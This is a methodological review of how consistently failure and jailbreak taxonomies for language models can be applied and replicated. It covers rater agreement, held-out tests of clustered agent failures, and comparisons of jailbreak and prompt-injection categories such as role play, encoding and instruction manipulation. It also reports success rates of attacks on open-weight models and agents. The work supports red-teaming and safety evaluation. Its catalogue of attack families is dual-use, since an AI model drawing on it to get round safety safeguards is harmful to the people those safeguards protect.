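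The taxonomy has since had a first practical trial. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, October 2026) used it to select twelve known attacks and analysed eleven of them on eight open-weight models. The trial started from 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm. The models gave unsafe replies to 11.08% of the plain requests and 18.65% of the disguised ones. Human raters agreed more than the team had expected on whether replies were unsafe, but they did not judge which category an attack belonged to.

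The benchmark reports success rates by category, and role-play and template attacks were among the most effective. But with only eleven attacks across the whole taxonomy, each category's rate depends on very few of them, and another role-play attack might have done far worse. MLCommons recommends generating several variants per category, which would also allow a direct test of the taxonomy's usefulness. If success rates differ more between categories than within them, a category helps predict how dangerous a new attack will be. Otherwise, the categories may still help organise a test set, but they would be little help in predicting risk.

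### When an item fits more than one category

*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) is a detailed test, using maths problems, of whether people and models can apply a failure taxonomy consistently. Beesetty set out to measure how often a model notices a required part of a problem and then drops or misuses it, a failure the paper calls Compositional Collapse. Twelve models attempted word problems in eleven languages, producing 2,316 graded answers, of which 1,546 were wrong.

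A judge model, Claude Sonnet 5, looked for evidence of three kinds of failure in each answer: Collapse, Reasoning Drift (where a solution starts well but a later error derails it), and broken formatting. It could find evidence of more than one in the same answer. A program then checked for the three in a fixed order and assigned the first one it found, or a fourth category if it found none. It checked for Collapse first, and Collapse was the most common failure in all twelve models.

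But 50.1% of the failures had evidence for more than one category, nearly always Collapse and Drift together. When Beesetty made the program check for Drift first, Drift became the most common failure in eleven of the twelve models. Across all six possible orders, Collapse's share of failures ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%.

Let $A$ be the share of failures with any evidence for a category, and $B$ the share with evidence for that category and at least one other. If the program checks for the category first, the category's share is $A$. If it checks for the category last, only the failures that fit nothing else are left, so the share is $A-B$. For Collapse, $A$ is 76.4% and $B$ is 50.0%, so checking for it last gives 26.4%. Anyone who records all the categories that fit each item can work out the range from $A-B$ to $A$ without running a model again.

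The same check would be useful for jailbreaks. Under the MLCommons rule, a rater who sees a prompt with both role play and encoding has to decide which is dominant, and that decision affects the category shares just as the order of checks does. If raters recorded every category that fit before choosing one, readers could see how much the published shares depended on that choice.

### Whether raters agree

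Beesetty then asked native speakers of all eleven languages to judge 179 of the answers. They agreed almost perfectly with the judge model on whether an answer was correct, with a kappa of 0.932. For the 142 answers they considered wrong, they also said whether the answering model had noticed a key detail and then dropped or misused it, and on this they barely agreed with the judge model.

| | People found Collapse | People did not |
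|---|---|---|
| Judge model found Collapse | 38 | 56 |
| Judge model did not | 14 | 34 |

The two agreed on 72 of the 142 answers, or 50.7%. Chance alone would give 45.7%, so kappa was only 0.093.

To check whether the category was too vague to use, Beesetty had a second native speaker of each language rate the same 142 answers. These second raters gave a definite verdict on 121 of them, and on those they agreed fairly well with the first raters. Beesetty then ran the same judge model again, this time with the raters' instructions, word for word.

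| Raters compared | Answers | Kappa on Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| First and second groups of people | 121 | 0.659 |
| Second group and judge with its original instructions | 106 | 0.147 |
| Second group and judge with the human instructions | 106 | 0.636 |
| Judge with the original and with the human instructions | 106 | 0.197 |

So the problem was mostly in the judge's original instructions. They also counted details the model had invented, asked for evidence of every kind of failure in every answer, gave no example, and told the judge to rely on the reference answer. The experiment changed all of these at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most.

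These results are encouraging for people who see taxonomies as tools, since a short definition and one example were enough to get people and a model to agree. But both groups of people saw the same example, and may have agreed partly because it led them to the same narrow reading. The second group also labeled 21 of the 142 answers "unclear", and counting these as Collapse lowers the agreement between people to 0.467. The results also cover only one category, tested on problems with only eight underlying structures.

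A second judge model would not have revealed the fault. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro used the original instructions, its agreement was 0.333 with the original judge but at most 0.090 with either group of people. Two models can agree because they share flawed instructions, so people still need to check a taxonomy that only models have applied.

Some of the disagreement came from two maths problems whose Bengali and Chinese translations left out that a group of puppies had spots. In one case, the correct answer to the translated problem was 11%, but the answer key gave 89%. The judge found Collapse in 27 of the 32 answers to these faulty translations, while the two groups of people found it in 4 and 8. This spurious pattern would recur in a random split of the answers, but not in a block split that kept both faulty problems on the same side.

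### Recurrence needs reliable labels

If raters can't apply a category consistently, a test of whether it recurs can find a change that didn't happen or a recurrence that isn't meaningful. The original judge found Collapse in 66.2% of the 142 wrong answers, and the first group of people found it in 36.6%. If one team had used that judge on March's failures and another had used people on April's, they might have reported that the category had shrunk by nearly half when nothing had changed. If both had used the judge, the share would probably have recurred, but people would not have recognised the category.

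Similar shares don't guarantee that raters agree either. In an interim sample covering six languages, the judge found Collapse in 62.1% of failures and people found it in 58.6%, but kappa was only 0.280 because they often applied the label to different answers.

Random labelling errors also hide real differences between categories. Take two equally common tactics, one that succeeds 40% of the time and another that succeeds 10% of the time. If a rater puts 20% of each in the wrong category, the measured success rates become 34% and 16%, and the gap shrinks from 30 points to 18. In general, if two raters each make errors at rate $e$, independently of each other and of whether the attack worked, then

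$$\kappa=(1-2e)^2,\qquad \text{measured gap}=(1-2e)\times\text{true gap}=\sqrt{\kappa}\times\text{true gap}.$$

A kappa of 0.659 would preserve about 81% of the gap, while a kappa of 0.093 would preserve about 30%, leaving 9 points. With 100 attacks in each category, the margin of error on the gap is about 12 points, so a real difference could easily seem to have disappeared in the second dataset. Real errors rarely follow such a simple pattern, and judges that share instructions make many of the same mistakes, so their agreement can make the labels look more reliable than they are.

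Researchers should therefore measure agreement between raters before they test whether a labelled category recurs. Clusters computed directly from text embeddings can be compared without raters, but labels matter again once someone names those clusters and uses the names to sort new attacks. Labels also matter when the clustering uses a language model's description of each item, as in WILDTEAMING and ProbeAgent.

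### Using a taxonomy to improve agents

This view also holds that a taxonomy should help with some task. Cemri and colleagues test this with AdaMAST, which builds a taxonomy of failures from one agent system's transcripts. A language model proposes categories for the agent system as a whole, for roles within it (such as a component that checks answers) and for the subject matter, then removes duplicates.

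Before the system accepts the taxonomy, four models use it to label held-out transcripts, five per round. The taxonomy passes if the models' average agreement (kappa) on broad areas of failure reaches 0.75 and coverage reaches 0.70. Otherwise the system edits the categories and tries again, for up to five rounds. Five transcripts is a small sample, and repeated attempts make it easier to pass by luck. Cemri and colleagues point out that passing shows only that the models apply the categories consistently, not that the categories are correct.

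An outside check used TRAIL, a set of 117 agent transcripts that four software engineers had labelled with 20 hand-written categories. AdaMAST produced its own taxonomy for these transcripts without using the engineers' labels, and a panel of four models then applied it. The panel's kappa with the engineers was 0.725 for three broad areas (reasoning, planning and system failures), with a label counted if at least two of the four models chose it. Kappa was 0.761 when one model was enough and 0.645 when three were required.

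On the 20 finer categories, kappa was only about 0.34. After a round of discussion, pairs of models on the panel agreed with each other at 0.59 to 0.79, but each model agreed with the engineers at 0.30 to 0.33. As with Beesetty's second judge, the models agreed far more with each other than with people. AdaMAST's broad areas are therefore much better supported than its individual categories.

The gains in performance are easier to see. Cemri and colleagues compared AdaMAST with methods that used no taxonomy and with MAST, their earlier general list of 14 failure types.

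| Task | Without a taxonomy | MAST | AdaMAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redesigning an agent system, tested on 655 olympiad problems | 87.9% | 89.5% | 91.9% |
| Fixing software with SWE-agent, 50 tasks | 60% | 68% | 70% |
| Fixing software with Claude Code, 50 tasks run three times | 64.0% | 67.3% | 70.7% |
| Choosing the best of five attempts by the Terminus 2 agent | 71.2% | 68.5% | 73.0% |
| Choosing the best of five attempts by Claude Code | 61.2% | 69.0% | 72.4% |

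In the SWE-agent comparison without a taxonomy, the agent still reviewed its work in free text at the same points in each task. The list of failures therefore seems to help beyond making the agent pause and check. But SWE-agent solved only one more task with AdaMAST than with the general list, 35 instead of 34.

Swapping in a taxonomy from the wrong subject is a better test of whether the categories themselves matter. When Cemri and colleagues used a taxonomy built from olympiad mathematics to choose between Terminus 2's attempts, accuracy was 74.2%, slightly higher than with the matching taxonomy. For Claude Code's attempts, accuracy was 72.4% with either taxonomy. On Terminus 2, the first five of the 44 matching categories also did as well as the full set. Cemri and colleagues explain that the selection procedure can ignore unhelpful categories and rely on general features of a transcript,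 such as the number of errors.

The match seemed to matter more when a model read the taxonomy directly to redesign an agent system. On a set of 40 science questions, accuracy was 37.8% with the matching taxonomy and 35.6% and 33.3% with two mismatched ones. Even the larger difference is fewer than two questions, so this is weak evidence that the right categories matter.

Applying a taxonomy too strictly can make predictions less accurate. In another experiment, models predicted whether an agent's run had succeeded. On a set of maths problems, making them go through the taxonomy category by category before answering lowered their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on successes and on failures) by 13 to 24 percentage points. The models found real flaws in runs that had succeeded anyway and wrongly predicted failure.

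### Detecting jailbreaks with a taxonomy

The closest equivalent for jailbreaks is an experiment by Giarrusso and colleagues. They gave GPT-5 the user's side of 91 dialogues in which an attack had succeeded, and asked whether the user was attempting a jailbreak. It recognised 65.9% of the attacks without their taxonomy and 78.0% with it.

GPT-5's verdict changed on 15 dialogues with the taxonomy. It caught 13 attacks that it had previously missed and missed 2 that it had caught. If the taxonomy had made no difference, changes in either direction would have been equally likely, and a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. So the taxonomy very probably made GPT-5 flag more of these dialogues.

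The test contained no harmless dialogues, so we can't tell from it whether the taxonomy made GPT-5 better at distinguishing attacks from ordinary use. A detector that called everything a jailbreak would have scored 100%. A long list of attack techniques might just make the model more likely to flag any dialogue. For example, if a service had 10,000 dialogues, 100 of them attacks, and the taxonomy raised the share flagged by 12 percentage points among both attacks and harmless dialogues, the service would catch 12 more attacks but also raise nearly 1,200 more false alarms.

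Giarrusso and colleagues also asked GPT-5 to identify the techniques in each dialogue. With the taxonomy, it found on average 26% of the correct broad families, up from 22% without it, and 20% of the more specific techniques, up from 14%. It flagged most of the attacks but failed to recognise most of the techniques. The improvement in detection therefore may not have depended on putting attacks in the right categories, just as AdaMAST's gains didn't always depend on the right taxonomy.

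The attacks in this test also came from the red-teaming exercise that Giarrusso and colleagues had used to refine their taxonomy. A stronger experiment would use attacks from other sources, mix in harmless dialogues, and compare the taxonomy with an unrelated list of the same length.

### Useful, but for which data?

Supporters of held-out testing can reply that a category may be useful and still describe only the data it came from. AdaMAST's results illustrate this. Cemri and colleagues built taxonomies for six subject areas and compared them in pairs. On average, only 14% of the categories in a pair appeared in both taxonomies. When they reduced the categories to general failures, such as running out of context or repeating the same step, the average rose to 50%.

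They regard the low overlap as evidence that the system adapts properly to each subject. That is reasonable for a team repairing a single agent, because its categories don't need to apply to anyone else's. Low overlap would be a serious weakness in a taxonomy published as a general account of how agents fail.

Even a purely practical use usually involves new data. Emergency categories work because next week's patients will have mostly the same kinds of problem as this week's. A company that plans next year's safety tests around a list of tactics assumes that those tactics will still matter. Its claim that the list is useful is therefore partly a prediction, and results from the attacks used to write the list are likely to overstate how useful it will be.

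The usefulness of a taxonomy can also be tested on held-out data. Cemri and colleagues rebuilt the taxonomy from some kinds of task, then tested its use for choosing between attempts at other kinds. In the two set-ups with room for improvement, accuracy was at least as high as before. But mismatched taxonomies had done about as well in the same procedure, so this result supports the procedure more than the particular categories.

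The two approaches still lead to different decisions about rare attacks. A tactic that appears twice in a thousand attacks is unlikely to form a cluster in either half of a split dataset, so a recurrence test will give no reason to keep it. A safety team may reasonably give it a category anyway if a single success could do serious harm.

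## Do failure clusters recur in withheld transcripts?

Researchers have run several direct tests, nearly all in 2026, of whether clusters of model failures recur outside the data that produced them. Depending on the test, they withheld some of the failures, the tasks, the model that describes the failures, or the model that fails. A cluster can pass one of these tests and fail another. No study used the full procedure of label transfer, fresh clustering and cross-tabulation.

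### Withholding a quarter of the failures

The ProbeAgent study by Huang and colleagues comes closest to an ordinary held-out test. They ran 22 agent configurations. Each paired a language model with a harness, the software that manages the model's context and determines when a run ends. A builder model used 14 benchmark tasks as seeds to create 347 new test environments. The system sorted 1,244 failures from the agents' failed runs into 565 groups.

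A language model then wrote a description of each group. In one group of eight failures, for example, agents hand a customer over to a human and then stop without taking the required closing steps. A description had to fit every failure in its group and none of the 15 most similar failures outside it. The model wrote such a description for 536 of the 565 groups.

Huang and colleagues set aside every fourth failure, about 311 in all, before grouping the rest. A model read descriptions of the resulting groups and either assigned each withheld failure to a group or reported no match. For each assignment, it then compared the withheld failure with the group's first member, without the description, and judged whether the two had the same cause. It confirmed 88.5% of the assignments.

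That is a form of label transfer, and the 88.5% figure excludes every failure that matched no description. Huang and colleagues don't report how many failures the model assigned. The earlier Good-Turing estimate was that about 29% of new failures would fit no group. If the model had assigned the other 71% and confirmed 88.5% of those assignments, about 63% of the withheld failures would have had a confirmed match.

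OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol built the environments, explained the failures, wrote the descriptions, made the assignments and confirmed them itself. If it tends to explain different errors in the same words, it will probably also judge them to be the same error.

An experiment on the grouping rule gives some idea of how a bad grouping scores. With the full method on 961 failures, the model confirmed 91.8% of assignments. When Huang and colleagues dropped the rule against chaining, most of the failures fell into one group, yet the model still confirmed 78.0% of assignments, and 70.7% in a repeat. A grouping they regard as badly wrong can score above 70%, so 88.5% is less impressive than it would be if bad groupings scored near zero.

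### People check the descriptions

Two human annotators provided a more independent check. Huang and colleagues drew 30 withheld failures at random from those the model had assigned to groups with descriptions. They paired each failure with its assigned description and with the description of a similar group. The annotators judged all 60 pairs without knowing which description had been assigned to the failure or what the model had decided.

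The two annotators accepted 28 and 26 of the 30 assigned descriptions, an average of 90.0%, and each rejected 25 of the 30 alternatives, or 83.3%. The model's assignments therefore weren't just a product of its own vocabulary. With only 30 failures, though, the 95% confidence interval for the acceptance rate is roughly 74% to 97%. The annotators also reviewed only failures that the model had assigned to a group, so their judgments don't measure how much of the withheld data the groups cover.

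In about one case in six, an annotator thought that the neighbouring group's description also fitted or couldn't tell whether it did. Some of the 565 groups may therefore be the same error described in two ways. Such duplicates wouldn't lower the acceptance rate, but they would lower an agreement score such as the adjusted Rand index if someone clustered the withheld failures from scratch.

### The same tasks on both sides

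Withholding every fourth failure doesn't withhold any tasks. Huang and colleagues break down their main set of 16 configurations by seed task, and five tasks supply about 94% of its group counts. One of them, a customer-service dialogue at a bank, supplies 234 of the 720 recorded failures.

The counts therefore strongly suggest that the withheld failures come from the same seed tasks as the discovery failures, and often from the same environments. The 347 environments produced an average of 3.6 failures each, and a single failed run can contribute several. If the list keeps failures from one environment together, withholding every fourth failure will usually leave some of that environment's failures in the discovery set.

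When ProbeAgent finds a new kind of failure, it builds related tasks, and any failures on those tasks join the collection. This makes the overlap worse, because a withheld failure can come from a task built to repeat a failure in the discovery set.

Faulty tests can also produce clusters that recur. In a manual audit of 20 environments, Huang and colleagues found a wrong expected answer or an ambiguous output format in six. If a checker requires a format that the instructions don't mention, several agents will fail in the same way, and their failures can appear in both the withheld transcripts and the rest.

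A block split by seed task would remove most of these problems without any new agent runs. The system could form groups from four of the five large seed tasks and try to place failures from the fifth, repeating this until each task has been withheld once. The confirmed share would probably fall, and the size of the drop would show how much the groups depend on particular tasks.

### New tasks that should trigger the same error

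ProbeAgent's related tasks also provide a much harder test. Each explanation of a failure includes a trigger, the condition that supposedly caused the error. The builder model creates new tasks that keep this trigger but change details such as the subject, the data or the output format. If an agent analysed a spreadsheet and never saved its report, a new task might require it to query a database and save the result. The same agent attempts the new task, and a model judges whether the agent repeats the error.

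An explanation passes if the system has tested at least three new tasks and the error has appeared in at least two thirds of them. Of Huang and colleagues' 239 explanations, 119 reached this stage within the budget.

| Outcome | Explanations | Share of the 94 with enough tests |
|---|---|---|
| Recurred in at least two thirds of the new tasks | 20 | 21% |
| Recurred in some, but fewer than two thirds | 26 | 28% |
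| Never recurred | 48 | 51% |
| Fewer than three new tasks tested | 25 | – |

About half of the testable explanations never recurred, but this doesn't mean that half of the errors were flukes. An agent may make an error only occasionally. Suppose it makes the error in a fraction $p$ of attempts and tries each of three new tasks three times, the number of attempts that ProbeAgent's search uses. If the attempts are independent, the chance of never seeing the error is

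$$(1-p)^9.$$

An error that the agent makes in 10% of attempts has about a 39% chance of not appearing, compared with only 4% for an error it makes in 30% of attempts. The test therefore detects frequent errors well but misses many occasional ones. It is also fairly lenient, because an error counts as recurring in a task if it appears in any of the attempts. An error with a 30% rate would pass about 73% of the time.

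An error may also fail to recur because the explanation named the wrong trigger, or because the new task didn't contain that trigger. The builder has to recreate the cause of a failure from a written explanation, which is much harder than copying the task.

The 88.5% and the 20 out of 94 are compatible because they come from different kinds of test. The held-out test checks whether an existing description fits a run that has already failed. In the test on new tasks, the agent may succeed or fail for another reason. For example, another failure from the same banking task could easily fit the customer-service group's description, even if the agents would never make that mistake when booking a hotel.

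The two tests also have different units, since one scores assignments to groups and the other scores explanations of single failures. Across the whole collection, only 33 of the 565 groups have pooled evidence from new tasks that meets the criterion, and 404 have no linked test. The held-out result gives some support for sorting next week's failures on the same tasks, but a developer who wants to know which kinds of failures will recur in new work should rely on the results from new tasks.

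### Asking a second model to describe the errors

Transcripts are usually clustered by what a language model wrote about them, so another model might produce different clusters. Pham, Le and Luu (2026) tested this in *GRACE*, using step-by-step reasoning about a supplied text. They had ten models answer questions from four datasets, two based on Wikipedia passages and two on logic exams. One of those models, Qwen3.5-27B, was then run again to criticise the individual steps in its own words, and it flagged more than 30,000 as unfaithful to the text.

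Clustering these criticisms gave 138 clusters, which people merged into eight categories. Four cover errors of inference, such as reversing a condition, and four cover misuse of evidence, such as inventing a fact. The first attempt at the inference categories put about 10,700 logical errors into a single cluster, so Pham and colleagues asked the model to extract the logical structure of each error and clustered again. This gave 53 smaller clusters, which people merged into the four inference categories.

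To see whether the categories were specific to Qwen, they had Google's Gemma-4-31B criticise the same steps, then placed each criticism in the original cluster with the nearest centroid. The average cosine similarity to that centroid was 0.849, which they took as evidence that the new criticisms fell inside the existing clusters.

The similarity of 0.849 is hard to interpret without a null model. Every criticism has a nearest centroid, even one that belongs to no cluster, and HDBSCAN had left 14% of the original criticisms unclustered. Descriptions of different errors also tend to resemble one another. In a small check on 12 failures that people had labelled by hand, Huang and colleagues found an average raw similarity of 0.704 between failures of the same kind and 0.656 between failures of different kinds. They used another embedding model, so their scores aren't comparable with 0.849, but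 they show that two descriptions can be very similar without concerning the same error. Pham and colleagues could have compared 0.849 with the similarity to a randomly chosen centroid, or with the score for new criticisms by Qwen.

The shares of the four evidence categories differed by at most three percentage points between the models. Among the inference categories, Reversed Reasoning dropped from 25.7% with Qwen's criticisms to 13.3% with Gemma's, mostly because Gemma's criticisms fell into two neighbouring categories instead. Even the stable shares don't show that the models agreed on individual steps, because two raters can use a category equally often and still apply it to different answers, as Beesetty's maths experiment showed. Since both models criticised the same steps, a kappa for each category would measure their agreement directly.

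### Rediscovering the eight categories

Pham and colleagues also reran the whole process with Gemma writing the criticisms and naming the clusters. People again merged the clusters and arrived at the same eight categories. Each category contained at least one cluster, and every cluster fit into one. This is stronger evidence than the similarity score because the new clustering could have produced different categories.

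The result depends heavily on how people merged the clusters, however. In the original run, they put a cluster called "Direct Context Contradiction" under Contradiction. In the rerun, they put one called "Direct Contextual Contradiction" under Wrong Argument Reading, probably because it came from the logic exams, which have their own four categories. That may well be right, but it shows how much freedom they had. If they already knew the eight categories, they could have fitted many different sets of clusters into them. A merge by people who had never seen the original list would be more convincing.

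The category sizes were less stable than the list of categories. Evidence Neglect made up 5.2% of the evidence errors when Pham and colleagues placed Gemma's criticisms in the old clusters (label transfer). Its share more than doubled, to 11.7%, when they clustered Gemma's criticisms afresh (rediscovery).

People could at least apply the categories consistently. Pairs of annotators who labelled 2,044 steps reached a kappa of 0.75 on error type, even though Pham and colleagues had deliberately chosen traces on which model judges disagreed.

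Neither experiment used new reasoning steps, so they test whether the categories depend on the critic, not whether the same errors occur elsewhere. The types of error seem to depend heavily on the source of the data. At least 98% of errors in the exam datasets were inference errors, while at least 97% in the Wikipedia datasets were evidence errors. A team with only the exam datasets would have found almost nothing of the evidence half of the taxonomy. A fairer test would derive categories from one exam dataset and check whether they recur in the other.

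### Withholding whole models

*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) clustered test questions mainly by which models fail them, with only a small weight on the text. A biology question and a programming task can therefore share a cluster if the same six models fail both. The main experiment used 18 models and 1,253 questions from six benchmarks, and produced 25 clusters. At least one of four leading models had failed each question.

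Saban then left out each model in turn, rebuilt the clusters from the other 17 and predicted which clusters the missing model would mostly fail. Copying the results of the most similar remaining model gave an average AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.74 for a majority vote of the remaining models. The AUC here measures how well the predictions separate clusters that the model mostly fails from clusters that it mostly passes. It could be calculated for 17 of the 18 models, and the averages cover only those.

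The gap shows that a model's weaknesses resemble those of its closest relatives more than those of models in general. But the clusters may contribute little to the gap. Saban could test this by making the same predictions for arbitrary groups of questions, or for the original benchmarks. Finding the most similar model presumably requires some of the missing model's results, and the score will be too high if those results come from the questions being predicted.

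Leaving out one model can also leave its close relatives in the pool, which contained three sizes of Llama 2, two versions of GPT-5.4, and both Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku. With a related method that averages over the five most similar models, the AUC ranged from 1.00 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.51, or chance level, for Yi-34B, which had no relatives in the pool. Saban attributes the weak results for older open models to missing data, since 12 of the 18 models had results on only three of the six benchmarks. Leaving out whole families would help show whether the weak results come from missing data or from a lack of related models.

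The number of clusters also depends on how missing data are filled in. Saban used each model's average result, which gave 25 clusters, but other methods gave 10 or 14. The questions were the same throughout, and the withheld models covered the same range of ability as the rest, so Saban does not claim that clusters built from older, smaller models would apply to much stronger ones.

FailureScope includes a weak null model. Saban kept the clusters fixed, shuffled each model's results across the questions and measured how compact the clusters were. None of 1,000 shuffles matched the real score. However, the algorithm had fitted the clusters to the real results, so they would fit shuffled results badly even if the real results contained no separate groups. A sound comparison would recluster each shuffled dataset, but Saban judged that this would take too much computation.

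The cluster names were unreliable. A second model relabelled the 15 clusters from an earlier version, and its labels gave the same type of failure for 11 of them, with a kappa of 0.25. It classified only 54.7% of sampled questions as matching their cluster's label. A pattern of passes and failures can therefore recur in a new model even when the cluster's name is wrong.

The clusters were nonetheless useful for choosing questions. With 50 questions spread across the clusters, Saban recovered the order of a withheld model's weaknesses with a rank correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.64 for questions spread across the benchmarks. With 100 questions, spreading them across the benchmarks worked slightly better, at 0.76 compared with 0.74.

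ProbeAgent's results suggest that narrower groups of failures recur less often across models. Among the 20 configurations with any failures, 4 of the 9 pairs that differed only in model version or harness shared at least one group, compared with 26 of the other 181 pairs. The agents didn't all attempt the same tasks, and some contributed far more failures than others, so these figures don't show how much of the difference is due to the models and how much to the search for failures.

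Saban also clustered the outcomes of 630 attacks on agents in a sandbox, a sealed test environment. For one family of attacks, a model judge recorded success in 73% to 100% of runs, depending on the target. The sandbox logged no network command in any of the 210 runs. The agents had described the harmful script without running it, and the judge had counted the descriptions as successes. If someone had split the judge's labels at random, both halves would have shown the same falsely high success rate.

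### Rebuilding a taxonomy from another sample

*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, by Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), covers a much wider range of failures than the other studies. They sampled about 7,000 wrong answers by 83 models on 35 datasets. A language model explained and labeled each error, then built a taxonomy of 17 categories from the labels. They report coverage of 95.2%, but they measured it on the same errors used to build the categories.

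Their rebuilding tests are more informative. With a larger sample and a reworded prompt, they matched 15 of the original 17 categories, missing only the two rarest. With a smaller model and half the original sample, they matched only 9, although these included most of the common ones. Because the model and the sample size changed together, it is unclear which caused the drop.

The researchers matched the categories by hand, and some matches are loose. They paired "Naming/Symbol Error" with "Data Retrieval or Lookup Error", and "Unit Conversion Error" with "Incorrect Data Handling". A stricter standard would leave fewer than 15 matches. Labeling one set of errors with both taxonomies and cross-tabulating the labels would show whether the paired categories contain the same errors.

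Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) provide a rougher comparison between two collection processes. In *PROBELLM*, the predecessor of ProbeAgent, they mixed equal numbers of failures from existing benchmarks and from their own adaptive search, then clustered them together. Only a small fraction of the clusters contained failures from both. They present this as evidence that the search finds new kinds of failure, but it also means that most clusters didn't recur across the two sources. Some of the separation may reflect differences in subject matter rather than in the underlying mistakes, because the search deliberately looks for unfamiliar topics and the embeddings include the question as well as the error.

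### Comparing clusters with an expert list

Researchers can compare their clusters with an expert list of failure types when one exists. Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, made this comparison for robots in simulated kitchens. They used a model to explain 100 videos of failures and a language model to sort the explanations into clusters. An expert taxonomy of the same failures had eight types.

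A language model scored how similar each cluster was to each expert type. Gupta and colleagues averaged the best score for each type, which gave a coverage of 0.90 for single runs and 1.00 for several runs combined. They withheld no failures, so these scores measure agreement with experts on known data. The measure is also lenient, since a simpler method that produced four clusters with names as vague as "Robot planning failures" and "Flawed robot plans" still reached 0.875.

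Gupta and colleagues did use new data to test whether their clusters were useful. They gave clusters from car-crash videos to a model that watches for danger, then tested it on 200 videos from a separate dataset. Its F1 score, which balances missed dangers against false alarms, was 77.9% with the clusters and 69.6% without. An unrelated list of dangers might also have helped, as mismatched taxonomies sometimes did in AdaMAST. Gupta and colleagues also say that there is no single canonical taxonomy of failures.

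### The tests side by side

| Study | What the researchers withheld or changed | Result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues (ProbeAgent) | Every fourth failure, but no tasks | The model confirmed 88.5% of its assignments; people accepted 90.0% in a sample of 30 | Descriptions fit further failures, probably from the same tasks |
| Huang and colleagues (ProbeAgent) | The original task | 20 of 94 testable explanations met the criterion; 48 never recurred | Some errors carry over to new tasks, but many weren't seen again |
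| Pham and colleagues | The model describing the errors, but not the reasoning steps | People arrived at the same eight categories; some shares changed by half or more | The list of categories doesn't depend on one critic, but their sizes do |
| Saban | One model at a time, but no questions | AUC of 0.88, against 0.74 for a majority vote | Similar models have similar weaknesses on the same questions |
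| Ashury-Tahan and colleagues | The sample and the prompt, or the sample and the model | 15 or 9 of 17 categories reappeared | Common categories are more robust than rare ones |
| Huang and colleagues (ProbeLLM) | Nothing; they pooled failures from two sources | Few clusters contained failures from both | Clusters can depend heavily on how researchers look for failures |
| Gupta and colleagues | Nothing; they compared clusters with an expert list | Coverage of 0.90 for single runs and 1.00 for combined runs | Clustering can find categories that resemble those of experts |

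## Do separately built jailbreak taxonomies find the same categories?

No one appears to have found clusters in one set of jailbreaks and then looked for them in a set that other people collected independently. The evidence is indirect and comes mostly from comparing published taxonomies. A few broad categories, such as role play and obfuscation, recur. Finer categories match poorly, their proportions vary greatly, and some of the agreement exists because later taxonomies include categories taken from earlier ones.

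### The nearest test, on prompt injections

The closest thing to a cross-dataset test concerns prompt injections, which override the instructions of an application or its user. *SoK: PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) sorts these attacks into six classes by how the attacker builds the text. A language model labelled 4,663 attack templates from 13 benchmarks by class and by technique within each class. The researchers then embedded the templates and clustered them without using the labels.

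The clusters matched the labels moderately well. The researchers set the number of clusters to 33 to match the number of techniques in the labels. The adjusted Rand index was 0.39 when the embedding model was instructed to represent how a prompt is built, and 0.14 without that instruction. HDBSCAN, which determines the number of clusters from the data, found 2, 4 or 16 depending on the embedding. With two of the three embeddings, it left at least 70% of the templates unclustered.

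In a coarser run with ten clusters, two templates from the same benchmark shared a cluster 98% of the time if they used the same techniques and 39% of the time if they didn't. If two templates used the same techniques but came from different benchmarks, they shared a cluster only 0.3% of the time.

Damianakis and Psounis compare that 0.3% with 15% for random pairs, but the cluster sizes imply that the 15% includes pairs from the same benchmark, so the gap doesn't show that sharing a technique makes templates less likely to cluster together. In six of the ten clusters, only one benchmark supplied a substantial share of the templates, so templates from different benchmarks would rarely land in the same cluster, whatever their techniques. Templates mostly cluster by technique within a benchmark and by wording across benchmarks.

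People who demand data from a different source would predict this pattern. It may not fully carry over to jailbreaks, although jailbreak datasets also have their own recognisable wording.

### Fourteen clusters for fourteen categories

*The Art of the Jailbreak* clusters harmful requests about cyberattacks and presents the result as validation of its hand-made list of categories. The list had 14 categories and the clustering produced 14 clusters, a match that is easy to mistake for a replication.

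The number of clusters matches the number of categories because the researchers set k-means to produce 14 clusters. The contents matched less closely, since broad categories such as malware and social engineering were spread over several clusters.

More importantly, the clusters and the categories describe the same prompts. The researchers didn't set any prompts aside for testing, so the result can't show whether either grouping fits new data. The prompts were also plain requests without jailbreak tactics. To replicate the result, researchers would cluster requests that someone else had collected, without fixing the number of clusters at 14, and check whether the same groups appeared.

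### Taxonomies from different collections

The older collections are mainly of historical interest. Anthropic's red-teaming transcripts, which Ganguli and colleagues described in 2022, are tagged by attack technique, but Giarrusso and colleagues note that the tags aren't public. HackAPrompt, a 2023 competition, gathered about 600,000 prompts, and its organisers listed 29 techniques from the competition and the literature. In 2024 Scale AI released 537 multi-turn jailbreaks by human red teamers, sorted into seven techniques with the help of the red teamers' notes.

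*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 15,140 prompts posted in online communities between December 2022 and December 2023, of which 1,405 were jailbreaks. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues, 2025) combined this collection with 78 older jailbreaks and extended an existing taxonomy to cover newer prompts.

| Taxonomy | Source of the attacks | Categories | Commonest category | Test on outside data |
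|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkins and colleagues | Mostly prompts from online communities | 15 patterns in 4 types | Character role play, 41% of labels | They applied an older list to newer prompts |
| Giarrusso and colleagues | 48 students attacking one Italian model | 7 families, with 31 techniques at the next level | Impersonation and fiction, 51.0% of dialogues | None |
| Maple and colleagues (MLCommons) | Research papers and practitioners' lists | 4 families, 8 categories, 17 end categories | No count of real attempts | None |
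| Damianakis and Psounis | 20 public prompt-injection datasets | 6 classes, 34 techniques | Instruction manipulation, 99% of benchmark templates | They applied the labels to attacks from one competition |

The MLCommons taxonomy has kept the same categories since February 2026. Maple and colleagues adopted it without changes for the October benchmark, but this isn't evidence that the categories recur. They used the taxonomy to choose the attacks, so every attack in the benchmark already fit one of its categories.

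### Matching the categories

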